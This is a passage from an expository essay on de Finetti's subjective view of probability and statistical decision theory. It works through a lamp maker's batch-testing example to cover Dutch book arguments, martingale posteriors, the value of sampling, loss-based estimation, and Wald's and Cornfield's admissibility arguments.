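- Also before the test, the opponent charges him 14.99 dollars for a ticket that pays 195.50 if exactly three lamps fail.
- If three lamps do fail, the opponent buys a ticket on "bad" from him at his new price of 100 dollars.

If some other number of lamps fail, the conditional bet is called off and the maker has lost 14.99. If three fail, he has bought a ticket on "bad" for 295.50 and sold one for 100, which costs him 195.50 whether or not the batch is bad. The side ticket pays him 195.50, so he again loses 14.99.

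Howson answers with the case of someone who is certain of a fact today but has reason to think that a brain lesion may make him doubt it tomorrow. His probability today for the fact, given that he will doubt it tomorrow, is still 1, because the lesion is no evidence against it. Yet he can predict that his probability will be lower tomorrow. The bettor in Lewis and Teller's argument could win money from him, even though he has made no error in reasoning.

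The Dutch philosopher Bas van Fraassen accepted the opposite conclusion, that a person who supposes he will hold a certain probability tomorrow must, on that supposition, already hold it today. That seems wrong for anyone who expects to be ill or drunk. Howson credits the explanation to David Christensen, who published it in 1991. Two prices accepted at the same time can contradict each other, but accepting one price on Monday and a different one on Tuesday shows only that a person changed his mind.

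The betting argument also depends on what evidence a person might receive. In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow notes that the theorems behind it assume that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. The maker's test satisfies this if he always gets an exact count. If a foreman might instead tell him only that "at least three" failed, that report and an exact count could both be true, and the theorems no longer apply.

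Howson thinks an ideal reasoner who has worked out beforehand what each result would mean would move to the conditional probability as a matter of course, provided the evidence is not about his own future beliefs. Real people discover consequences they had not foreseen and may reasonably revise their plans. De Finetti seems to have found updating in this way too obvious to argue for. In 1974 he wrote that prior and posterior probabilities differ only because they belong to different moments and different states of information. His betting argument requires the odds-maker's plans to be coherent, but the advice to stick to them also assumes that he has learned nothing else and thought of nothing new.

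### Starting from predictions

Since θ is often a fiction, de Finetti preferred to assign probabilities to things people will observe. The statistician Harry Roberts had urged the same in 1965, and de Finetti said his own theorem had exactly the same aim. After three failures, the maker can report the probability that the next lamp will fail, 0.70 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.058, instead of the 0.30 probability that the batch is bad. He can also work out how many returns to expect. Seymour Geisser spent much of his career arguing that statisticians should predict observable quantities instead of estimating parameters. In the 1980s Dawid proposed judging a forecasting system only by the forecasts it actually issued and what then happened.

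A person can begin with predictions and never write down a prior. He states a probability for the first event, then one for the second given each result of the first, and so on. Fortini and Petrone explain that any such list is coherent and fixes a probability for every sequence, but does not guarantee exchangeability. Suppose someone gives a success probability 0.5 at first, 0.7 after a success and 0.4 after a failure. Success then failure has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while failure then success has 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so he has made the probability depend on the order, perhaps without intending to. For exchangeability, his predictions must ignore the order of past results, and at every stage he must give the next two results the same probability in either order.

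Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, built a general method of inference on predictions. They argue that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations, since anyone who had seen the entire population would know its average or its proportion of defects exactly. So they have a computer fill in the missing observations. It draws the next observation from the current prediction, updates the prediction as though that observation were real, and repeats these steps until the quantity of interest settles. The computer does this many times, starting each run from the real data, and they treat the distribution of the results as the posterior.

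After seven whites in ten draws from Pólya's urn, a computer can simulate thousands of further draws, many times over. Each run ends near a different proportion of whites. These final proportions average 0.67, and about two-thirds of them lie between 0.54 and 0.80. Their distribution matches the posterior that Bayes' theorem gives for the contents of the hidden urn. The American mathematician Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that this match holds quite generally. In one example, Fong and colleagues repeatedly simulated 1,000 further observations after ten real ones and came very close to the ordinary posterior.

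The method gets its name because its predictions form a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. In Pólya's urn the prediction is now 8/12. The next ball is white with probability 8/12, which would move the prediction to 9/13, and black with probability 4/12, which would move it to 8/13. The average of 9/13 and 8/13, weighted by these probabilities, is again 8/12. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) includes a short proof that for exchangeable yes-or-no events the prediction always equals the expected limiting frequency, so it is a martingale and converges to the limiting frequency.

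Fong and colleagues then dropped the prior. A statistician may use any prediction rule whose simulated futures converge, even one that does not make the data exchangeable. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) lists extensions to time series, mixtures of populations and quantile prediction. *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) applies the idea to the rate at which events occur, and *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) applies it to regression. *TabMGP* (2025) takes its predictions from TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to predict missing entries in tables of data. It also points out that the name "martingale posterior" is misleading, because any rule whose predictions converge will produce a posterior, whether or not they form a martingale.

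Like de Finetti, this work focuses on observable things, but it often leaves out the person whose opinion the predictions express. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* describes the method as "prior-free", meaning that nobody states a prior explicitly. The statistician's choice of prediction rule then takes the place of the prior, and may be harder to examine. De Finetti made a similar complaint in 1974 about logicians who proposed (m + 1)/(n + 2) as a rule of inference in its own right. He thought the formula was right only for someone whose opinions led to it, and otherwise arbitrary.

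A reasonable-looking rule can also imply an absurd opinion. In *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference*, Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues (2026) consider somebody who always uses the past frequency of white balls, m/n, as the probability that the next ball is white. If the first ball is white, the rule gives probability 1 to white on the next draw and on every draw after it. Anyone who held this rule from the start would therefore have to be certain that all the draws will be alike. Yet m/n and (m + 1)/(n + 2) soon become nearly equal. They are 0.70 and 0.67 after seven whites in ten draws, and 0.7000 and 0.6996 after 700 in 1,000.

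Dreassi and colleagues find it unclear how Fong and colleagues avoid this problem, since Fong and colleagues recommend using the past frequencies in one version of their method. The simulation runs sensibly if it begins after the tenth draw. It is then a Pólya urn that starts with seven white balls and three black. But the statistician cannot claim to have believed in the rule all along, because ten draws of mixed colours would have been impossible under it.

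Fortini and Petrone raise a different worry, about how fast a rule reacts to data. If each new observation barely moves the predictions, the simulated futures hardly differ and the posterior looks very precise. A rule that never changes its prediction gives complete certainty without learning anything from the data. They leave open which rules learn fast enough for their stated uncertainty to be trustworthy.

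### When the model is wrong

Suppose that 12 of the maker's 25 lamps fail. This result is about 26,000 times as probable with 10% defective as with 4%, so Bayes' theorem raises his probability that 10% are defective from 0.10 to 0.9997. But even with 10% defective, 12 or more failures in 25 would happen only about once in 670,000 tests, so a sensible maker would conclude that neither percentage is right.

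The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that statisticians therefore need two kinds of reasoning. They can use Bayes' theorem to estimate the unknowns in a model as long as they assume that the model is adequate. To criticise the model, they compare the data with what it predicted as a whole, which is in effect a significance test. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that good Bayesian statisticians already work like this. They fit a model, simulate data from it, and change the model if the simulations differ from the real data in important ways, rather than assigning probabilities to every rival model and letting Bayes' theorem choose.

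Subjectivists can reply that the maker got into trouble by giving every other percentage a probability of zero. De Finetti called discarding improbable hypotheses "much more arbitrary and dangerous" than giving them a little probability. If the maker instead gives a probability of 0.01 to "something else", with all percentages equally likely, any number of failures from 0 to 25 has probability 1/26 under that hypothesis. After three failures, the probability of "something else" is about 0.005, too small to make a practical difference. After 12 failures, Bayes' theorem alone raises it to 0.9997, which all but discards the old percentages, and the maker's probability that the next lamp fails is (12 + 1)/(25 + 2), or 0.48.

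That works for alternatives the maker thought of. Suppose the 12 failures were the first 12 lamps, and the other 13 all worked. Someone watching would suspect that the tester was faulty until it warmed up, and would expect the next lamp to work. The maker still has to give a 0.48 probability that it fails, because he judged the lamps exchangeable, and under that judgement the order cannot matter. To learn from the order, he would have needed to give some probability beforehand to an opinion in which order matters, and to do the same for each of the countless other ways a test can go wrong. A check like Box's does not require such a list. The maker can compare the run of 12 with simulated tests and see that something is wrong before he has any idea what it is.

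In 1974 de Finetti allowed a person to change his initial probabilities after looking at their consequences, if the consequences showed that the initial numbers had never expressed his real opinion. He forbade changing them to reach a conclusion the person prefers for other reasons. The maker can therefore say that he never really believed the order was irrelevant and assumed it only to save work. This is honest, but the theorem then no longer covers the most important change of opinion in the test. The maker could also count the 12 failures twice, if they lead him to suspect a faulty tester and he then cites them as strong evidence for it. To avoid that, he has to ask how probable he would have found a faulty tester before the test, which is hard to answer honestly afterwards.

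The British statistician Stephen Senn doubted that anyone could state beliefs as completely as de Finetti required. Gelman, in *U-PHIL*, agreed that the approach is impossible in practice. He asked why a person who could write down a prior he believed in would not just look at the data and write down his posterior. De Finetti could accept the suggestion. He quoted Lindley's remark that no probabilities are more basic than others, so the maker may state his posterior directly if he finds that easier. Bayes' theorem then lets him check it against his prior and the data, which is useful because few people could guess that three failures should raise a probability of 0.10 to 0.30.

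Gelman's objection is stronger for large problems. The maker has to weigh only two or three hypotheses, but a model of a drug's effect in forty hospitals may have hundreds of unknown quantities. No doctor has an opinion about all of them jointly. Gelman's school builds such a model from convenient pieces, including the prior, and keeps it only as long as it passes the checks. He complained that Senn had overlooked this other Bayesian approach, adding, "De Finetti is no longer around, but we are!"

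## Turning a test into a choice of action

The maker still has to ship or keep a batch after testing it, whatever he believes about it. In 1951 de Finetti objected to statisticians who spoke of accepting a hypothesis, because a person chooses an action, and he later extended the objection to the whole subject. His 1960 essay *Evolution Towards a Synthesis* (de Finetti, 2010) described tests, estimates and experimental designs as the theory behind operational research, which uses mathematics to plan operations and spread from military strategy to business. De Finetti thought its practitioners had to be clear about what they wanted, what they could do and what they did not know. This got them past puzzles that had occupied statisticians for decades.

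By 1974 de Finetti was comparing a decision to a shop bill. A bill multiplies each quantity by its price and adds up the results. In a decision, the quantities are the possible gains and losses, and the price of each is its probability, as in an insurance policy. He admitted that some people found this dull, but said nobody had suggested a nobler way of adding up bills. He blamed the phrase "accept or reject" for most of the confusion in statistics. He compared it to a rule that forbids any mention of degrees and makes people call a glass of water either infinitely hot or at absolute zero.

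His 1951 example of a production line, on which every item is defective and the inspector accepts one in a hundred, is easy to judge in this way. Anyone who knows what the line produces assigns probability 1 to the next item being defective, so accepting it always incurs the full loss. The rule is bad for that person, whatever the size of the loss.

### Where the maker draws the line

Suppose the maker has changed filament suppliers and now assigns a probability of 0.20 to a batch being bad. Marketing a bad batch still costs him 10,000 dollars. Withholding a good one costs him the profit he would have made on it, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. He tests 25 lamps as before.

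Bayes' theorem is quickest to apply using odds, the probability that the batch is bad divided by the probability that it is good. His odds before the test are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and the test multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. For three failures, the ratio is 3.78, which raises the odds to 0.94 and the probability that the batch is bad to 0.486. The expected loss from marketing is therefore 0.486 × 10,000 ≈ 4,857 dollars, and the expected loss from withholding is 0.514 times the profit.

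| Lamps that fail, of 25 | Probability that the batch is bad | Expected loss if he markets | If he withholds, profit 5,000 | If he withholds, profit 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 474 | 4,763 | 953 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 1,172 | 4,414 | 883 |
| 2 | 0.262 | 2,615 | 3,692 | 738 |
| 3 | 0.486 | 4,857 | 2,572 | 514 |
| 4 | 0.716 | 7,158 | 1,421 | 284 |

If the profit is 5,000 dollars, marketing a bad batch is twice as costly as withholding a good one, and he should withhold the batch if three or more lamps fail, which is the rule he was already using. If the profit is 1,000 dollars, the ratio is ten to one and he should withhold it after a single failure, even though the lamps and his opinion are the same in both cases.

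In general, he should withhold when the likelihood ratio exceeds

(probability of good × loss from withholding a good batch) / (probability of bad × loss from marketing a bad batch).

With the larger profit, this limit is (0.80 × 5,000) / (0.20 × 10,000) = 2, and with the smaller one it is 0.4. In their best tests, Neyman and Pearson also reject when the likelihood ratio passes a limit, but they set it by fixing alpha first. For de Finetti, the limit comes from the person's beliefs and losses, and the error rates follow from it. A limit of 2 gives an alpha of 0.08 and a beta of 0.54, while a limit of 0.4 gives an alpha of 0.64 and a beta of 0.07. Journals would not publish a test that rejects a true hypothesis 64% of the time, but this maker is right to use one because he often gives up a small profit to avoid a large loss.

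All this treats a loss of 10,000 dollars as ten times as bad as a loss of 1,000, which may be false for a small firm. Cifarelli and Regazzini describe how de Finetti would find the correct figures. He would ask how much the maker would pay to be rid of an even chance of losing 10,000 dollars. If the maker says 6,000, then losing 6,000 is half as bad for him as losing 10,000. The next question would be about an even chance of losing 6,000, and so on down. The answers might show that losing 1,000 is only a fourteenth as bad as losing 10,000. The maker would still withhold after one or more failures, because that rule is best whenever the larger loss is between 7.5 and 20 times as bad as the smaller.

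### What the 5% limit takes for granted

The calculation can also be reversed to find the losses that would justify a given rule. With 25 lamps, a maker who keeps alpha below 5% withholds the batch if four or more fail. If he gives a bad batch a probability of 0.20, that rule is best only if marketing a bad batch costs between 0.4 and 1.06 times as much as withholding a good one. Few manufacturers who pay for returns would agree to that. Someone who began with a probability of 0.05 could use the same rule if marketing a bad batch cost him two to five times as much as withholding a good one. The rule therefore commits a maker to some combination of losses and beliefs, but doesn't show what either is separately.

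The commitment changes with the size of the sample. If he tests 500 lamps and still uses the 5% limit, he withholds the batch when 28 or more fail, which gives an alpha of 0.049. But 28 failures in 500 is 5.6%, much closer to a good batch's 4% than to a bad batch's 10%, and the result is 122 times as probable if the batch is good as if it is bad. His probability that it is bad has fallen to 0.002. Withholding it makes sense only if releasing a bad batch costs at least 489 times as much as withholding a good one. A maker who applies the 5% limit to both samples therefore acts as if testing more lamps made a bad batch hundreds of times more expensive. De Finetti noted in 1960 that statisticians had already found, from within their own theories, that criteria built on an arbitrary level contradict one another.

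Neyman and Pearson can answer this objection, because they left the balance between the two errors to the investigator. An investigator with 500 lamps would see that this rule almost never leads to marketing a bad batch, and would lower alpha. So the objection counts against the customary 5%, not against their theory. But the investigator still has to decide how far to lower alpha, and that depends on how common bad batches are and how serious each mistake is.

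Savage at first hoped to keep the usual methods and give them a better justification. In *From Wald to Savage*, Giocoli (2011) explains that this is why Savage's 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*, has two halves. The first builds a theory of rational choice, and the second tries, without success, to derive the standard tests and estimates from it. In a new preface, Savage (1972) wrote that the book had "reluctantly" admitted, for device after device, that he could find no justification, and that only Freud could explain how his early promise to justify them had survived so many revisions. He now considered almost all tests based on tail areas ill-founded. These tests add up the probabilities of the observed result and every more extreme one, as tests with a 5% limit do. He thought they succeed, at best, approximately and by accident.

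De Finetti was less harsh about the old methods. In 1960 he said that much past work was still valuable, as long as people judged each method by how close it came to the correct answer. The maker's rule of withholding at three or more failures meets that standard when his profit is 5,000 dollars. When his profit is 1,000 dollars, the rule does worse than not testing at all, and he can calculate this before the test.

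### What a sample is worth

Before he tests anything, the maker can work out the expected loss of each rule he might follow. Take the profit of 1,000 dollars. Withholding from one failure upwards has an expected loss of

0.80 × 0.640 × 1,000 + 0.20 × 0.072 × 10,000 = 655 dollars.

Withholding at two or more failures has an expected loss of 754 dollars, and withholding at three or more has an expected loss of 1,135. Statisticians call the rule with the smallest expected loss for a given prior the Bayes rule for that prior, which here is to withhold at two or more. He would reach the same rule by waiting for the result and then choosing the better action, as in the table. De Finetti wrote in 1951 that for one person, or several who share an opinion, the Bayes rule is the best rule and nothing remains to discuss.

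Without a test, the maker would expect to lose 2,000 dollars by marketing and 800 by withholding, so he would withhold. The test lowers his expected loss to 655 dollars, so it is worth 145 dollars to him. Under the old rule, his expected loss would be 1,135 dollars, more than if he had withheld without testing.

De Finetti (2017), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference*, a lecture he gave in 1977, defined the value of information as the highest price a person should pay for it. He said that information has value only for somebody who can act on it. He gave the example of a restaurant keeper ordering food for the next day, who would like to know how many guests will come and what they will eat. The full value of that knowledge is what he should pay a fortune-teller who was never wrong. Weather forecasts, holidays and past experience are all worth less. For the maker, an infallible fortune-teller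 is worth 800 dollars, because the maker would then never make a mistake, so no test of any size can be worth more.

Free information never has negative expected value, since a person can ignore it, but using it can still lead to a worse result. If the batch is bad, there is a 7% chance that no lamp in the sample fails. The maker would then market the batch and lose 10,000 dollars, whereas without the test he would have kept it. Before the test, he gives the combination of a bad batch and no failures a probability of only 0.014. De Finetti compared this to someone who sensibly swaps one lottery ticket for ten and then sees the one he gave away win first prize.

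A sample also costs money. If each lamp costs 3 dollars to test, the maker can compare samples of different sizes, using the best rule for each.

| Lamps tested | Expected loss after the test | Value of the test | Cost | Value less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 800 | 0 | 42 | −42 |
| 25 | 655 | 145 | 75 | 70 |
| 50 | 482 | 318 | 150 | 168 |
| 100 | 284 | 516 | 300 | 216 |
| 150 | 180 | 620 | 450 | 170 |
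| 200 | 112 | 688 | 600 | 88 |

Of these sizes, 100 is the best. In the first row, even if all 14 lamps work, the odds that the batch is bad fall only to 0.101, and the maker will market only if they are below 0.1. He would withhold whatever happened, so the test would waste 42 dollars. In textbook terms, the test has low power, meaning a low probability of rejecting the hypothesis when the alternative is true. In the decision analysis, it is useless to this maker, though it might be useful to one with a higher profit.

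The maker does not have to fix the number of lamps in advance. Giocoli writes that in 1943 a captain in the United States Navy complained that tests of naval shells were far too long. The captain said a seasoned ordnance officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that one method of firing was better, but the statisticians' plan still required firing more shells. Two economists took the problem to Wald, who devised a test in which the experimenter decides after every observation whether to stop. If the maker tests his lamps this way and three of the first five fail, his odds on a bad batch are 3.4. It would then take 55 working lamps in a row, at a cost of 165 dollars, before marketing became the better choice, so he should stop testing and withhold the batch.

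De Finetti concluded that designing an experiment is an ordinary purchase, in which the buyer chooses the information whose value most exceeds its cost. The buyer must still say beforehand what he will do with each possible result. This is simple when testing a batch of lamps, but much harder for a research team whose results will go to people with other plans.

### Estimates

The same reasoning applies to estimating a quantity, which means choosing a number knowing that an error will cause some loss. Suppose the batch contains 1,000 lamps and the maker has to tell his returns department how many defective ones to expect. After three failures in the sample, he assigns a probability of 0.514 to there being 40 defective lamps and 0.486 to there being 100.

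If the loss is the square of the error, the expected loss of naming a number *a* is

(*a* − *m*)² + the variance of the quantity,

where *m* is the mean of his probabilities and the variance does not depend on *a*. He should therefore name the mean, which is 0.514 × 40 + 0.486 × 100 = 69. In this simplified example he is certain that the batch does not contain 69 defective lamps. So 69 cannot be a hypothesis that he accepts. He picks it because it keeps him from being too far out either way.

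If the loss is the size of the error, he should name the median, the value that the quantity is equally likely to be above or below. Raising his number by one brings him one closer if the truth is higher and one further away if it is lower, so he should keep raising it only while the truth is more likely than not to be higher. Here the median is 40. After a fourth failure it would jump to 100, while the mean would rise only to 83.

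De Finetti's quadratic penalty for stated probabilities is the first of these losses, applied to an event that counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Cifarelli and Regazzini report that in 1935 he was already proposing to estimate an unknown distribution by a typical value of the posterior, such as the mean or median. The choice of loss determines which typical value to use.

Losses are often larger in one direction than the other, and then neither the mean nor the median is generally the best choice. Suppose the restaurant keeper gives 40 guests a probability of 0.3, 50 guests 0.4 and 100 guests 0.3. The mean is 62 and the median is 50. If an uneaten meal and a guest sent away each cost him 5 dollars, he should prepare 50 meals, at an expected loss of 90 dollars. If a guest sent away costs 20 dollars instead, the expected loss is 315 dollars for 50 meals and 190 for 100. He should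 then add meals until the probability that they are enough reaches 20 / (20 + 5), or 0.8, which happens at 100 meals. Reporting the mean as the best estimate, without asking about costs, would have given him the wrong number of meals in both cases.

### Testing an exact value

Most tests in research are of whether some effect is exactly zero, and the corresponding action is less obvious than when a test compares two kinds of batch. *The analogy between decision and inference* (2016) notes that accepting and rejecting are not yet courses of action. Some people take "accept" to mean "act as if the hypothesis were true", which is more precise. For a farmer testing a fertiliser, acting as if it had no effect means not buying it. But he would also not buy it if it had a small effect, so zero is not the point at which his action changes.

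Suppose the fertiliser costs 30 pounds a hectare and wheat sells for 200 pounds a tonne, so the farmer breaks even if the fertiliser adds 0.15 tonnes a hectare. Suppose too that he had no strong opinion beforehand, so his probabilities after a trial centre on its result. A large trial shows a gain of 0.10 tonnes with a standard error of 0.03. The result is more than three standard errors from zero, so the usual test rejects "no effect". But he should not buy, because he would spend 30 pounds to gain about 20. A small trial of another brand at the same price shows a gain of 0.25 tonnes with a standard error of 0.20. The test does not reject "no effect", yet he should buy, since he expects to gain 50 pounds for his 30. His probability that this brand will not pay for itself is about 0.31, so before he buys for the whole farm he might ask what another trial would be worth.

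When the gain is proportional to the effect, as it is here, his choice depends only on the mean of his probability distribution for the effect. His uncertainty about the effect matters when he decides whether to gather more evidence. The usual test mixes these two questions by dividing the estimate by its standard error.

Some exact values deserve attention. The student who tasted the tea is right about each cup with probability exactly 1/2 if she is guessing, and an experimenter can seriously believe that she is. If he gives guessing a probability of 0.9, and gives 0.1 to her always being able to tell, then five correct cups raise the probability that she can tell to 0.78. He can use that probability to choose an action only when he has something to decide, such as whether to pay for a longer trial.

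Another case is a scientist deciding whether to leave a small effect out of a formula. Let *m* be the mean of her probabilities for the effect and *s* their standard deviation. Suppose her loss is the squared error, plus a fixed penalty *k* for the work of measuring one more thing if she keeps the term. Keeping it at its mean value has an expected loss of *s*² + *k*, and dropping it has an expected loss of *m*² + *s*², so she should drop it when *m*² is less than *k*. Under the customary test, she drops it when *m* is within about 2*s* of zero, or when *m*² is less than 4*s*². The two rules agree only if *k* equals 4*s*². As data accumulate, *s* shrinks, and she will eventually keep an effect under the test that is too small to be worth measuring.

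A test of an exact value does not correspond to a single action. To turn it into a decision, as de Finetti does, the farmer must specify a break-even point and the scientist how much simplicity is worth, numbers that the test itself did not require.

### Whether inference is nothing but decision

This approach replaces tests, estimates and designs with choices. A stronger claim is that inference itself, or learning from data, is the same thing as deciding what to do. Some of de Finetti's remarks, and more of Savage's, suggest this.

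In 1960 de Finetti wrote that coherent preferences among actions and coherent evaluations of probability and utility are completely equivalent, so a person who refuses to evaluate probabilities because they are subjective must admit that he cannot choose anything. In 1974 he discussed the distinction between inductive reasoning, which is forming conclusions from evidence, and inductive behaviour, which is following rules for action. Fisher and Neyman both maintained this distinction, though they disagreed about much else. De Finetti said that his approach solved the question "by identifying the two processes".

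Savage went further in his 1951 review of Wald's book, writing that "all problems of statistics, including those of inference, are problems of action", as Giocoli relates. He illustrated the theory with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella, and suggested that one could in principle regard a whole life as a single act. His 1954 book contrasted an older "verbalistic" outlook, in which statisticians decide what to say, with a "behavioralistic" one, in which they decide what to do. This view was not limited to Savage's side. *Decisions conclusions and utilities* (2016) notes that Neyman and Savage both regarded their theories as theories of rational behaviour, and that Fisher, the great exception, dismissed decision theory as "statistics for shopkeepers".

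The best evidence that de Finetti did not equate inference with decision is his 1977 lecture. He described inductive reasoning as a distinct link, with its own function, in the chain from what a person knew beforehand to the choice that person makes. He called choosing the action with the highest expected utility Bernoullian, after Daniel Bernoulli, the eighteenth-century mathematician who proposed valuing gambles by utility. He kept the word Bayesian for the change of probabilities when new information arrives. A manufacturer who decides about a batch without testing it makes a Bernoullian choice without any induction. De Finetti also complained in the lecture that the usual methods merge all the steps into a "black box" that takes in data and puts out advice. He could hardly have made that complaint if he had thought the steps were the same.

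De Finetti's criticism of Neyman also fits this reading. In 1959 lectures quoted by Cifarelli and Regazzini, he objected that when Neyman's followers accept a hypothesis they perform "a mechanical act", which expresses no judgement that the hypothesis is true. If he had thought inference was only behaviour, he would have had no reason to object that the judgement was missing. He also gave examples of probabilities that involve hardly any decision, such as a mathematician's confidence that an unproved theorem is true, though he added that this confidence guides what the mathematician works on.

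De Finetti also held that opinions must not change with the stakes. Suppose the maker, whose profit is 5,000 dollars, is nervous about returns and wants to withhold the batch after a single failure. He could get that result by raising the loss from a bad batch to 50,000 dollars or by pretending that his prior probability is 0.56. For this one decision, it makes no difference which he does. But if he then uses the 0.56 to order replacement lamps, he will order 73 for a batch of 1,000 when his real opinion calls for 52. And if he sells insurance against the batch being bad at 0.20 on the dollar and buys the same cover elsewhere at 0.50, he loses 0.30 on each dollar of cover whether the batch is bad or not. De Finetti compared him to a draper who shortens the metre instead of raising his prices, which makes every other measurement in the shop wrong. The rule makes sense only if the maker can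 hold his opinion fixed while his losses vary.

The identity de Finetti stated in 1974 concerned only the calculation. In the same sentence he called behaviour admissible if it maximises expected utility according to admissible reasoning, so the reasoning has to come first. The equivalence he stated in 1960 does not turn beliefs into choices either. Under it, each determines the other, which is slightly too strong because, as he noted in the same essay, probability and utility are difficult to separate.

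A defender of the stronger reading can answer that stating a probability is an action and that the quadratic penalty is its loss. Inference would then be the decision to announce 0.486. This is formally correct, but under every strictly proper rule the maker announces the 0.486 he already believes, whatever the size of the penalty. In the decision about the batch, a change in the loss can change the decision. After two failures, the maker with a profit of 1,000 dollars and the maker with a profit of 5,000 both give a probability of 0.262, but the first withholds the batch and the second ships it.

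## Choosing an action without prior probabilities

To decide whether to market his batch, the maker needed two losses and a prior probability of 0.20 that the batch was bad. He could take the losses from his accounts, but the 0.20 was his opinion. Many statisticians who agreed that a test is a choice of action wanted to choose without a prior probability.

Neyman (1962), in *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, was willing to use Bayes' theorem when the problem supplies the prior. One of his examples is the offspring of a self-fertilised hybrid plant. If it shows the dominant trait, by Mendel's laws it is a pure dominant with probability 1/3 and a hybrid with probability 2/3. Suppose it fertilises itself and none of its ten offspring shows the recessive trait. This result is certain if the plant is a pure dominant and has probability (3/4)¹⁰, or 0.056, if it is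 a hybrid, so the probability that it is a hybrid falls to 0.10. Neyman saw no comparable source for a prior in the inspection of goods. The number of defective pairs in a lot of shoes from San Francisco, he wrote, probably has nothing to do with the number in a lot from New York. He called recipes for inventing the missing prior "dogmatic" and looked for decision rules with small error rates whatever the truth was.

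### Wald's theorem

Wald also rejected subjective priors. Giocoli quotes him as saying in 1939 that he used a prior only because it "proves to be useful in deducing certain theorems". Yet subjectivists came to use one of his theorems as a favourite argument.

A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Tossing a coin to choose between two of the maker's rules, withholding after two or more failures and withholding after four or more, gives an alpha of 0.14 and a beta of 0.52. This is inadmissible, because he could keep alpha at 0.14 and lower beta to 0.45 by always withholding after three or more failures and withholding with probability 0.34 after exactly two. Wald showed that when there are finitely many states, every admissible rule is the Bayes rule for some prior, so some possible opinion would make it the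 best choice.

The proof is easy to see on a graph with alpha on the horizontal axis and beta on the vertical, where each rule is a point. By choosing randomly between two rules, the maker can reach any point on the straight line between them, so the attainable points form a convex region. The best rules lie on its lower left edge.

Let *w* be the prior odds that the batch is bad, multiplied by how many times worse it is to market a bad batch than to withhold a good one. The maker's expected loss is proportional to alpha + *w* × beta, so rules with the same expected loss lie on a straight line whose slope depends on *w*. If he slides this line towards the corner where both errors are zero, the last attainable point it touches is his Bayes rule. The theorem reverses this construction by starting from an admissible rule. Because the region has no dents, anyone can lay a straight line against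 its edge at that rule, and the line's slope gives a *w* for which the rule is best.

| Withhold from | Alpha | Beta | Values of *w* that make this rule best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 0.64 | 0.07 | 1.88 to 5.02 |
| 2 failures | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.71 to 1.88 |
| 3 failures | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.26 to 0.71 |
| 4 failures | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.10 to 0.26 |

A manufacturer who withholds a batch with three or more failures therefore acts as if *w* were between 0.26 and 0.71. If marketing a bad batch costs him twice as much as withholding a good one, he acts as if his prior probability of a bad batch were between 0.12 and 0.26, even if he refuses to state one.

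### Cornfield's argument

The American statistician Jerome Cornfield turned this into an argument in 1967, and de Finetti quoted it at length in 1974. Cornfield said that anyone who accepts admissibility but denies that unknown states have prior probabilities is in an "awkward, if not untenable, position". Such a person either picks an inadmissible rule, and could have done better, or picks an admissible one, and so expresses a preference that is formally the same as assigning a prior. Cornfield thought a philosophical position was a very poor reason to use inadmissible rules.

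The first half of the argument is strong, because nobody has a good reason to keep a rule when another is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. The second half infers that sensible statisticians have priors from a formal match between admissible rules and priors. Lecam (1977), in *A Note on Metastatistics*, replied that admissible rules also match targets for alpha and beta. Suppose the maker sets himself a target of 0 for alpha and 0.46 for beta, which no rule can reach. Withholding at three or more failures misses each target by about 0.077. A rule that missed both by less would have a smaller alpha and a smaller beta, which is impossible because this rule is admissible. So this rule minimises the largest miss, and a suitable target exists for every admissible rule. Nobody concludes from this that all sensible statisticians have such targets, and Lecam saw no better reason to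 conclude that they have priors.

He also noted that the theorem can fail when people are not allowed to use every rule or to choose between rules by lot. Suppose a contract allows the maker only three plans: testing 25 lamps and withholding if at least one fails, testing 25 and withholding if at least four fail, or testing five and withholding if any fails. The last plan has an alpha of 0.18 and a beta of 0.59. Neither of the other plans beats it on both, so it is admissible among the three. But it is better than the first plan only if *w* is below 0.88, and better than the second only if *w* is above 0.97, so no prior makes it the best of the three.

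I think Lecam's reply is right for a single decision. A man may withhold at three or more failures because his father did, and he does not gain an opinion about filaments because a theorem matches his rule to a prior. De Finetti made better use of the match by asking whether the person could believe that prior or whether it was only that of a "Mr Somebody".

### Infinitely many states

Suppose somebody weighs an object on a scale whose errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gram, and reports the reading, 70 grams, as the weight. If the loss is the square of the error, reporting the reading has an expected loss of 1 whatever the true weight. This rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well for every weight and better for some.

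But it is not the Bayes rule for any ordinary prior. Somebody whose prior is normal, centred on 50 grams with variance *K*, should report

50 + 20 × *K* / (*K* + 1).

With a prior variance *K* of 100, he reports 69.8 grams. The larger the variance, the closer he comes to 70, but he never reaches it. His expected loss is *K* / (*K* + 1), and reporting the reading itself would add 1 / (*K* + 1). That extra loss shrinks toward zero as *K* grows but is never zero, so reporting the reading is only a limit of Bayes rules.

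Statisticians have repaired the theorem by allowing more kinds of prior. Heath and Sudderth (1976), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, used the finitely additive probabilities that de Finetti preferred. They called a rule extended admissible if no other rule beats it by some fixed margin in every state. They proved that if losses have an upper limit, a rule is extended admissible exactly when it is Bayes for some finitely additive prior. For squared error, which has no upper limit, they showed separately that reporting the reading is Bayes for a prior spread evenly over all numbers.

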